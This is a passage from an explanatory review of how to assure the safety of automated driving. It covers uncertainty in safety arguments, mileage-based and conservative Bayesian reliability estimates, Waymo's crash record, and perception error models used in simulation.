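Burton and Herd trace uncertainty through the whole system. The environment is complex and unpredictable, the sensors observe it imperfectly, and the technical system interprets these observations using models that may be wrong. All three contribute to what they call assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence in the completeness or validity of the safety argument. Nolte and colleagues redraw Burton and Herd's diagram with "risk" in place of assurance uncertainty, citing the standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This loses a useful distinction, since a car may be safe even though nobody can yet show it.

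Burton and Herd describe the goal of assurance using a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. He separated decisions under risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from decisions under uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes. Burton and Herd argue that when certainty is impossible, assurance should at least make releasing a car a decision under risk. Their condition for "acceptably safe" has the same form as the pfs. It weights each input by its probability within the ODD and requires the component to meet its guarantees often enough. They concede that nobody can characterise the distribution of inputs perfectly for automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

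They grade the resulting doubts using four levels from another economist, Sheila Dow. Applied to the day and night example, the levels look like this:

- **Level 1** is randomness in the world: whether a particular night scenario ends in failure.
- **Level 2** is the strength of belief that the data support, such as the width of the confidence interval around the night failure probability.
- **Level 3** is the completeness of the evidence: whether the nights in the test data resemble the nights on which the taxis will run.
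- **Level 4** is knowledge of the underlying structure: whether "day" and "night" are the right classes at all, or whether failures really follow wet road surfaces and low sun.

Standard statistics work well at the first two levels. At level 4, Burton and Herd hold that reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible and assessors must rely largely on judgement. A narrow confidence interval therefore proves little if the classes it is based on are wrong. Burton and Herd also grade the uncertainty at each level as mild, severe or ignorance, and a strong safety argument leaves only mild uncertainty at all four levels.

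Their worked example is a network that recognises pedestrians. They rate the uncertainty about whether developers have defined its inputs well enough as severe, and possibly as ignorance, because nobody fully understands what constitutes a pedestrian. Their suggested remedies are to restrict the environment, to keep collecting observations after release, and to simplify the requirement so that the network detects every obstacle, human or not.

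They conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if the environment and task are highly uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the task is well defined but the network is opaque. If environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". A large network driving a taxi through a city seems to belong in that group. This is their judgement of the methods of 2023, and they have not tested it on a series of real safety cases, but it is why they recommend starting in restricted conditions and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

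### When is a description sufficient?

No model will describe every street, so a requirement for a complete one would rule out every car. None of these papers gives a general rule for when a model is good enough. The test below is a synthesis of their arguments and does not appear in any of them. A system is sufficiently described, for a stated use and a stated criterion, if:

- developers have an evidence-based range for every quantity that could push the risk past the criterion;
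- the risk stays below the criterion when all these quantities take the unfavourable ends of their ranges together;
- the total includes an allowance for situations outside the model;
- developers have named in advance the observations that would show the model to be wrong, and someone is looking for them.

Suppose the criterion in the example is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and night driving makes up between 5% and 15% of scenarios. The failure probability is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at night and stays at 10⁻⁶ in the daytime. The worst combination gives 1.89 × 10⁻⁵, just inside the criterion. If night driving could reach 25% of scenarios, the worst case would be 3.08 × 10⁻⁵, and the developers would have to study demand more closely, improve the network or limit the hours of service. They would not need a finer model of daytime driving. The test is deliberately pessimistic, since the quantities are unlikely to all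 be at their worst at once. The ranges are still partly a matter of judgement.

### Is a sound process enough?

One objection to requiring a statistical model is that the safety case for the brake timer needed no estimate of how often the timer fails, so the safety case for a detector should not need one either. On this view, it is enough for developers to follow a rigorous process and add every reasonably practicable safeguard, and an estimated failure rate adds little except false precision.

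*Safe AI* calls an argument of this kind largely process-based, because it shows that developers followed prescribed good practice, and contrasts it with product-based evidence that the finished system is safe. Evidence about the process provides most of the assurance for the brake timer but less for a detector. Two teams could follow the same process with different data and produce networks with different error rates, and nobody could tell which network was better without measuring the errors.

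Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable usually requires estimates too. For example, lowering the confidence score above which a detector reports a pedestrian means fewer missed pedestrians but more needless braking, which can cause rear-end collisions. Choosing the safer threshold requires knowing how often each error occurs and what harm it does. Some safeguards are so cheap and obviously useful that they need no figures to justify them, but a developer who stops adding safeguards has at least roughly compared their cost with the risk they would remove. *Safe AI* suggests a counterpart to ALARP, "as certain/confident as reasonably possible", which also requires some way to gauge uncertainty.

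The objection does show that a safety argument cannot rest on numbers alone. Burton and Herd expect every such safety case to mix quantitative and qualitative claims, because the statistics rest on assumptions that only qualitative arguments can support. Zhao and colleagues, who favour statistics, warn that using them improperly can be dangerously misleading. How precise a model must be also depends on the criterion. Under ALARP, a rough ranking of risks may be enough, while a numerical limit on risk requires a defensible upper bound.

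### Situations nobody has imagined

A harder problem is that a model seems unable to include what its developers never thought of. *Safe AI* calls conditions that were previously unknown or even unknowable "black swans". Burton and Herd put such ignorance at level 4, which only someone with knowledge from outside the system can resolve.

Some black swans are combinations of conditions that a model could describe. *Safe AI* attributes the fatal crash of a Tesla into a white truck to a rare combination of the truck's colour, height and angle with a brightly lit sky. All four could be parameters in D, but the developers did not know that the car would fail in that combination. But no search through D will find a situation for which D has no parameter.

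How much unforeseen situations distort an estimate depends on where the estimate comes from. A random sample of real driving includes these situations in proportion to their frequency, because a crash counts whether or not anyone foresaw its cause, though the rarest may not have occurred in the kilometres driven so far. A model built from a list of known conditions omits them unless it includes a class for "anything else" with its own probability.

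The requirement on unlisted situations can be strict. In the example that passed the sufficiency test, the gap between the worst case and the criterion was 1.15 × 10⁻⁶. If the developers assume that the car fails in every unlisted situation, those situations must make up less than about one scenario in 870,000. Because listing more conditions cannot establish this, the developers need either a large sample of real driving, checked for situations that fit none of the classes, or evidence that the car usually copes with unfamiliar situations, for instance by slowing down.

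Even a large sample describes only the past, and a new kind of vehicle can appear on the roads a year after the system's release. Burton, writing as a safety expert at Bosch, thinks a perfect assurance argument will never be possible at design time, and wants continuous monitoring in the field to find weaknesses in the trained function and false assumptions about the environment. If monitoring shows that developers underestimated the risk, Nolte and colleagues expect them to reassess and update the system, and in severe cases to ground the fleet until they fix the problem.

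## How much can driving records prove on their own?

A vehicle's record on the road is the most direct evidence of its risk. Black-box assessment uses only that record, counting miles and failures and ignoring the vehicle's internal parts. It needs no list of conditions or measurements of the perception software, and it captures unforeseen situations as they occur. However, it requires many miles, and old miles easily lose their relevance.

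### RAND's 275 million miles

Suppose a car fails in any given mile with probability p, independently of every other mile. It completes one mile without failure with probability 1 − p, and n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the true probability is below p, the car must drive so far that a car with failure probability p would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives the test length:

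n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies this formula to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3, and the formula gives 275 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

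For small p, the required mileage is close to 3/p, so halving the target rate doubles it. Reported injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test takes only about 3.9 million miles. A single death during the fatality test would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Answering other questions about deaths takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its rate could be estimated to within 20%, and about 96 people would die during those miles. If the fleet's true rate were 20% below the human rate, their significance test would need about 5 billion miles to detect the difference.

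This argument predates automated cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND analysis mentions neither of its predecessors in aerospace, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, which appeared almost 25 years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone cannot support claims of very high reliability for software. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the formula requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation. In a Bayesian calculation, an assessor who starts out regarding all failure rates as equally likely and then sees t hours without failure can give only even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free.

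### Four assumptions about a mile

The formula requires each mile to be independent of the others, with the same failure rate, software and driving conditions throughout. None of these assumptions holds exactly on real roads.

Miles driven on the same trip are not independent, because they share the same weather, light and route. In an extreme case, a failure would occur on every mile of a 10-mile trip or on none of them. The fleet would then collect only one independent result per trip, and the required distance would rise from 275 million miles to 2.75 billion. Real dependence is weaker, but it also increases the required distance.

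The failure rate also varies by hour and season. This variation does not bias an estimate of the average rate if the record samples conditions in the proportions of the operational profile, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret mile-based testing. A test fleet that stays in the depot during storms does not sample in those proportions. Conditions also change when a service expands, so a clean record in Phoenix provides no evidence about driving in snow.

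The assumption that the software stays unchanged is the hardest to defend, since no developer would leave a car's software alone for 12.5 years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them.

The calculation is still useful as a best case. Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, who had worked on RAND's problem with colleagues, points out that a claim that fails even if nothing changes is certainly overoptimistic. The contributor also thinks it unrealistic to assume that an assessor knows only the mileage. Everyone who develops a driverless car takes precautions, which justify some confidence before the car drives its first mile.

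### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can use that earlier confidence. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the driving record. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, and a convenient choice may smuggle in optimism. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids having to choose one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe the general method, which has three steps:

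1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. An example is "I am 90% sure that the death rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile", a hundred times lower than the human rate. The assessor says nothing about how the other 10% is distributed.
2. These partial beliefs define a set of priors, which contains every distribution consistent with them.
3. The assessor updates every prior in the set with the same record and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

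In this example the worst prior has only two points. It puts the 90% exactly at the target t = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, because a lower rate would make the clean record look more like the work of a safe car. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, where an unsafe car has its best chance of a clean record. After n clean miles, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than b is

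0.9(1 − t)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − t)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ]

Confidence reaches 95% after about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief. With 50% prior confidence instead of 90%, the requirement would be 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's. Clean driving cannot raise the worst-case confidence in the target itself above 90%, because a car that misses the target could be only imperceptibly worse than one that meets it.

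Salako and Muhammad stress that the method is conservative only in a relative sense. The worst prior depends on the record, the claim and the statistical model, and it need not match anyone's beliefs. If the model leaves out something important, the "lowest" confidence may be too high.

### One failure of a safety monitor

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026), a follow-up paper, gives the example of a monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative) or by blocking a safe one (a false positive).

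Before seeing any operating data, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. The assessor also assumes that neither type of failure has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, and needs 95% confidence that the total is below some bound. These numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from ASIL D or whole-vehicle risk.

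Until the first failure, it makes no difference whether the assessor distinguishes false positives from false negatives. If their probabilities are p and q, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p − q)ⁿ, which depends only on p + q. By the same reasoning as for the car, 95% confidence in a bound ten times the target takes about 760 million correct decisions in a row.

If the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who records only "a failure" needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to get back to 95%. An assessor who also records the type of failure needs about 10 trillion under the worst-case analysis, a thousand times as many.

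The difference comes from what the worst prior allows. By this stage the bound is only slightly above the target, so the untyped analysis compares a safe monitor with one that is less than 1% worse. Both would produce a failure of either type about equally often, so a single failure hardly distinguishes them. But if the log records a false negative, the worst prior can include a safe monitor that fails almost entirely through false positives, with a false-negative probability of only 10⁻¹⁵, and an unsafe monitor that fails entirely through false negatives, with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The unsafe monitor is then roughly 100,000 times more likely to produce the observed failure. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total failure probability, and not for each type, the worst prior can include a safe monitor that never produces a false negative. Confidence then falls to zero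 after the false negative, and no finite number of correct decisions restores it.

Using the coarser record can therefore give the more optimistic answer, even though it looks cautious. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible combination and taking the lowest. For two failures, the possible combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

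Recording the types is not easy either. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, somebody has to work out whether the car would have hit anything without braking. That usually takes a simulation, which may be wrong. The paper does not model errors in the recorded types.

Dependence between decisions causes a similar problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that if an assessor's confidence in the system is below a certain level before testing starts, favourable results will eventually reduce it. According to the monitor study, this happens because a long clean run may only mean that a poor monitor has met a long stretch of easy conditions. In that study's example, any doubt about independence makes the worst-case confidence rise at first and then fall towards zero as clean decisions accumulate.

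### What survives a software update?

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant software updates, unless an extended model accounts for the update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that every version is likely to need some road testing of its own. For machine-learning components, it says that evidence from earlier versions is probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what has carried over.

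A more permissive approach uses reliability growth models, which fit the falling trend in failures as developers fix faults and extrapolate it to the next version. That version can still be worse, even after ten releases of steady improvement. Zhao and colleagues warn that such models cannot be trusted in advance and are especially problematic for highly reliable software.

An assessor can take a middle position by combining the old record with a belief that the new version is no worse. Suppose that, after seeing the old record and the tests of the new version, the assessor is 95% sure that the old version met the bound and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the bound before it drives a mile. This argument cannot guarantee more than 90% confidence,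 however long the old version drove. An excellent old record also makes it harder for the new version to be "no worse", so the assessor may have to lower the 90% confidence in that belief.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies CBI to this kind of belief. In its example, the software stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. Adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per scenario. The claim is that the failure probability in summer is at most 1 in 1,000 per scenario.

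After 200 clean summer scenarios, the reported worst-case confidence is 0.844 without any winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more are added.

These figures look somewhat generous. A prior with only four points satisfies all their stated conditions and gives about 0.85 instead of 0.899:

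| Share of belief | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Certain to fail | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

The paper omits its proof, so the calculation may rely on an unstated condition. Either way, old evidence is worth much less than new evidence here, even though the software is identical. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

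Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that address changes to the vehicle. One uses safe operation before the change as evidence, given a belief that the change is an improvement. Another also uses prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which is hard to justify for a learned perception system. Salako and Muhammad also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini in which the developer releases a system in stages. Each period of safe operation supports a prediction over a limited future period, which helps the developer decide how far to expand next. This limits the harm if the initial confidence was misplaced, though the developer would have to gather some of the evidence again for every new version.

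### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest public record comes from Waymo's robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
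|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, about 3, 183 and 80. The calculation treats the benchmark as known and every crash as independent. For serious injuries, Waymo had about 3 crashes, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. That count could rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" for this outcome if it cannot obtain a police report in time, but even 9 crashes would be an 84% reduction.

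The benchmark is a larger source of doubt than chance. It uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the any-injury comparison, Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police and adjusts the benchmark for them. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in these crashes would be about 74%. The weighting does not account for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

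Waymo's measured reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on each city's human benchmark. Its injury-crash rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has provided a partly independent check. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal regulator between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The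 judgements are subjective and the mileage figures come from Waymo, but the method doesn't depend on an estimate of unreported human crashes.

Together these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a comparison with sober, attentive drivers could look different. The record also combines many software releases. Waymo defends this as normal practice in safety research and says that recent miles dominate, but the result is still an average over versions, and the company uses a separate process to approve each new release. An average can also hide risk hot-spots, as a post in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion warns. A fleet with fewer crashes overall could still drive negligently in one kind of place or shift risk onto one group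 of road users. Waymo's totals are reassuring about pedestrians and cyclists, with 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 involving cyclists against 65.

The record proves much less about deaths. Waymo's mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but RAND's test requires a record without deaths, under constant conditions and with the same software. Waymo includes deaths under "serious injury or worse" and does not compare them separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over this distance. If Waymo had the same rate, there would still be a 5% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of at most one, so a record with a single death would not settle whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. The national rate is also a poor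 comparison because it counts people killed on all roads, including freeways.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, which covered all companies running such vehicles. But the mileage was small. In 2024 Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. At the national rate, less than half a death would be expected over that distance. An assessor could extend the injury results to deaths by assuming that Waymo's serious crashes are fatal as often as human drivers' are. But only about three serious crashes are on record, too few to test that assumption yet.

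## How are the errors of learned perception measured and modelled?

Serious crashes are so rare that Waymo had only about three in 271 million miles. Perception errors are far more common. A detector that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 sets of detections an hour, and engineers can compare each set with what was really there. They summarise these comparisons in a perception error model, a statistical description of how perceived objects differ from real ones under given conditions.

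### The real world plus an error

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, reduce perception to one equation:

perceived world = real world + error

The model represents the real world as a list of the objects around the car, with their positions, sizes and types, and the perceived world as the list that the planner receives. Errors are differences between the two lists, such as a missing pedestrian, a car that does not exist, a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, or a lorry reported two metres from its true position. The model treats the sensors and the network as one unit, so engineers do not have to describe how either works. However, they need a list of objects, which some newer driving systems do not produce.

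The version that Piazzoni and colleagues built has three parts:

- **Conditions.** They divide the surroundings into zones, using 30-degree sectors and rings 10 m wide, and distinguish four levels of visibility, from mostly hidden to almost fully visible.
- **Detection.** Each combination of zone and visibility has two probabilities: that the system detects an object it also detected a moment ago, and that it detects one it has just missed.
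- **Position error.** For a detected object, the errors in distance and direction follow a normal distribution.

Each combination therefore needs seven numbers, two for detection and five for position (two averages, two spreads and a correlation). Suppose a pedestrian is 35 m straight ahead and 70% visible. The program looks up the numbers for that combination and declares the pedestrian detected with probability, say, 0.95. It then multiplies the distance by a random factor such as 1.04, and the planner receives a distance of 36.4 m.

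This version has no separate speed error, although driving software often estimates speed from successive positions. If two positions 0.1 seconds apart have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the error in the resulting speed has a standard deviation of about 7 m/s. If both positions are 0.5 m too far away, the errors cancel and the speed is correct. Trackers reduce the speed error by averaging over many frames, but it still depends on both the size of the position errors and how they change over time.

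### Ten misses in a row

Timing matters even more for missed objects. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian in a given frame and the next nine is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. Suppose instead that 80% of misses are followed by another in the next frame, perhaps because the same shadow still covers the pedestrian. The average miss rate stays at 10% if about 2.2% of detections are followed by a miss. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about 1.3%, which is more than 100 million times higher.

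The car from the BMW example needs about 31 m to stop from 60 km/h. If a pedestrian comes into view 45 m ahead and the detector's misses are scattered, it loses at most one frame at the start, and the car stops with about 12 m to spare, provided the planner keeps braking through single missed frames. If the detector instead misses the first ten frames, the pedestrian is only 28 m away when braking first becomes possible, and the car hits them at about 22 km/h.

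The model with 80% persistence is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Piazzoni and colleagues use such a chain for detection. A Markov chain is simple to fit, but it can underestimate how often very long gaps occur. With 80% persistence, only about one gap in 650 lasts three seconds or more, whereas a detector that never recognises a certain person in dark clothing would produce such gaps more often.

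### Where the numbers come from

Engineers can set the numbers in a perception error model from their knowledge of the task, or fit them to real or simulated data, according to *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the British self-driving company Five. Fitting requires reference data showing what was really there.

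Piazzoni and colleagues compared the output of perception software with human labels. They replayed sensor recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They then matched each labelled object with a perceived one within 10 m of it and counted how often detections turned into misses and back. Many zones contained few objects, so the researchers used a smoothing method to draw those zones' values towards those of neighbouring zones.

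The matching limit and the labelling rate both affect the result. With a 10 m matching limit, a pedestrian reported 8 m from the true position counts as detected with a large position error, whereas with a 2 m limit the same report would count as a miss and a false detection. The labels come only twice a second, too infrequently to show a gap of three or four frames in a system that runs at ten frames a second.

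A second, independent set of sensors can replace the labels. Piazzoni and colleagues describe how Krajewski's team recorded road users from above with drones and compared their positions with the output of a lidar-based system. In simulation, the reference is exact because the simulator places every object. Hawasly and colleagues report that Five trained a small network to imitate the errors of a lidar detector in the simulator CARLA, and that the simulated car behaved much as it did with the real detector. This comparison was made entirely in simulation, so its result applies to the road only as far as the simulated sensor data resemble real data.

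Piazzoni and colleagues require that a car behave the same way with an error model fitted to real recordings as it would with its actual perception system, and checking this properly takes physical trials. They regard comparing the error distributions as easier but less effective.

### Injecting errors into a simulator

The main use of an error model is to corrupt the perfect object list in a simulator before the planner receives it. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) did this with hand-set errors and Apollo's planner. In one scenario, Apollo followed another car to a red light while the error model removed that car from the object list for periods of varying length. More frequent detection reduced collisions, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much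 more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

Frequent brief errors were fairly harmless when the obstacle was already in the lane, but they were dangerous when a jaywalking pedestrian was about to enter it. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track of them and treated them as a new object. As the probability of losing track approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their path would cross the car's, and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with the fatal collision between an experimental automated car and a pedestrian in March 2018.

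The 2023 study replaced the hand-set errors with those fitted to nuScenes. The table shows the share of 500 simulated runs in which the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or the other car.

| Sensors | Jaywalking pedestrian | Slower car ahead | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

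The camera-only system detected the jaywalker about as often as the other two systems. It failed because its position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision. Adding the slower car made the camera-only system safer, because Apollo drove more slowly behind that car. Even if the error model were perfect, the true rate of close passes could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence when none occur in 500 runs.

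In a third study, *CoPEM* (2022), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues hid a pedestrian behind a parked truck. Apollo passed all 500 runs with perfect perception, but only 426 when its chance of detecting the pedestrian depended on how much of them was visible. Instant reports from roadside sensors raised this to 499, but when the reports were delayed by 1.5 seconds, Apollo failed every run. Because an accurate position is of little use if it is too old, a perception error model also has to include delay.

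### Crashes too rare to simulate

Direct simulation stops working when the perception system is good. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that processes 20 frames a second and misses 1% of them, in a car that crashes only after a full second of misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing 20 frames in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and no computer could run enough simulations to see one crash.

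Innes and Ramamoorthy trained YOLOv3 on KITTI, a public dataset of traffic images. They fitted an error model to 37,498 labelled obstacles, with vehicle type, occlusion, position and rotation as the conditions. They then simulated one car following another in CARLA at 70 km/h, with 15 m between them. The front car braked abruptly, and the rear car braked only if the error model reported an obstacle within 10 m. They counted any gap below 2 m as a crash, and no crashes occurred in 10,000 ordinary runs.

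They therefore used importance sampling, which makes misses more common and weights each run to correct for this. If the sampler misses an obstacle with probability 0.5 where the error model gives 0.01, that step gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. A run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Over ten rounds of 100 runs, a small network learned to leave detection almost unchanged at safe distances and to add misses where they would cause a crash. Of the final 100 runs, 52 ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A cruder sampler that missed half the frames at every distance produced 77 crashes in 100 runs, but these were so unlikely under the error model that its estimate was about 10⁻⁴⁸.

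The method is efficient, but 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is probably far too low an estimate for a real car, because the error model treats misses as independent once the listed conditions are fixed. If 80% of misses were followed by another miss in the next frame, the probability in the opening example would be 0.01 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 1 in 7,000, instead of 10⁻⁴⁰. There is reason to expect some persistence, since the fitted model predicted only moderately well which obstacles YOLOv3 would miss, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Innes and Ramamoorthy name time of day, weather and reflections as factors the model is likely missing, and these rarely change from one frame to the next.

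### Designing a controller around the errors

Error models also allow engineers to prove results about a controller without simulating every case. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model missed detections as a Markov chain and add normally distributed measurement noise. They derive a condition under which a controller keeps the average squared deviation from the desired state below a fixed bound, and they give a way to compute controllers that satisfy it.

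They tested this on adaptive cruise control. In the easier case, the car ahead drove at a constant speed. Perception lost it after two seconds on average and found it again after a quarter of a second, so the car went undetected about 11% of the time. All four controllers kept a stable distance. In the harder case, the car ahead varied its speed and perception lost it after a third of a second on average, so it went undetected about 43% of the time. Only the controller designed by Yan and colleagues remained stable, and some of the others collided with the car ahead. The average detection gap lasted a quarter of a second in both cases, so gap length, which mattered most in Piazzoni's car-following runs, is not a sufficient measure either.

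A companion paper, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, adds a bounded bias, as when a sensor always reads slightly high. Yan and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials with detections missed at about 40% of steps. Only one of their two new controllers settled at the desired distance within the simulated period. The other approached it much more slowly, and the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, did not settle. But the average gap in detection lasted only about 0.03 seconds, which an ordinary tracker should bridge easily. The Intelligent Driver Model's failure to settle may partly reflect the input it received during misses.

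These guarantees concern averages, so they give only loose bounds on the probability of a crash. If the mean squared deviation were at most 0.25 m², Chebyshev's inequality would limit the chance of being at least 5 m off at any given moment to 0.25/25, or 1%, which is much too high for a safety case. Yan and colleagues also assume that engineers know the error rates in advance, though they acknowledge that these may vary with weather, traffic and lighting. Their controllers still receive a noisy estimate of relative speed during a missed detection, which is optimistic if the detector has lost the car altogether.

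### Why a benchmark score says little about safety

Public benchmarks usually count a detection as correct if the detected box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. KITTI requires 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. Mean average precision then combines missed objects and false detections into one score across all object types.

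This score gives every object of a type the same weight. Suppose two detectors are each tested on 10,000 objects, of which 500 are in the car's path. Detector A misses 200 objects, including 10 in the path. Detector B misses 100, including 25 in the path. B has the better detection rate but two and a half times as many dangerous misses.

Overlap is also a poor indicator of how harmful an error is. If a box 4.5 m long is displaced by 1 m along the road, its overlap score is 0.64, which is too low to count as a correct detection in KITTI, whether the car is reported too near or too far away. A planner can cope with a car reported too near, but it may brake late for one reported too far away. Benchmarks also often score each image separately, so ten scattered misses can get the same score as ten consecutive ones.

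Researchers have proposed scores that give more weight to nearby objects or to long gaps. Piazzoni and colleagues think such scores could fix these problems but would not apply to every planner, because one planner may react badly to a wrong label and another to a false detection. In their 2020 experiments, Apollo failed to handle a pedestrian standing in the road even with perfect perception, a failure that no perception score could have revealed.

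### From a test result to a failure rate in service

Even a well-chosen error rate applies only to conditions like those of the test, and only if the labels are correct. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) include both limits in their calculation in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. A failure occurs when the component misses a sign and nothing warns that its answer may be wrong. The probability of failure must stay below 0.002.

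The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there:

P ≤ f(1 − s) + s

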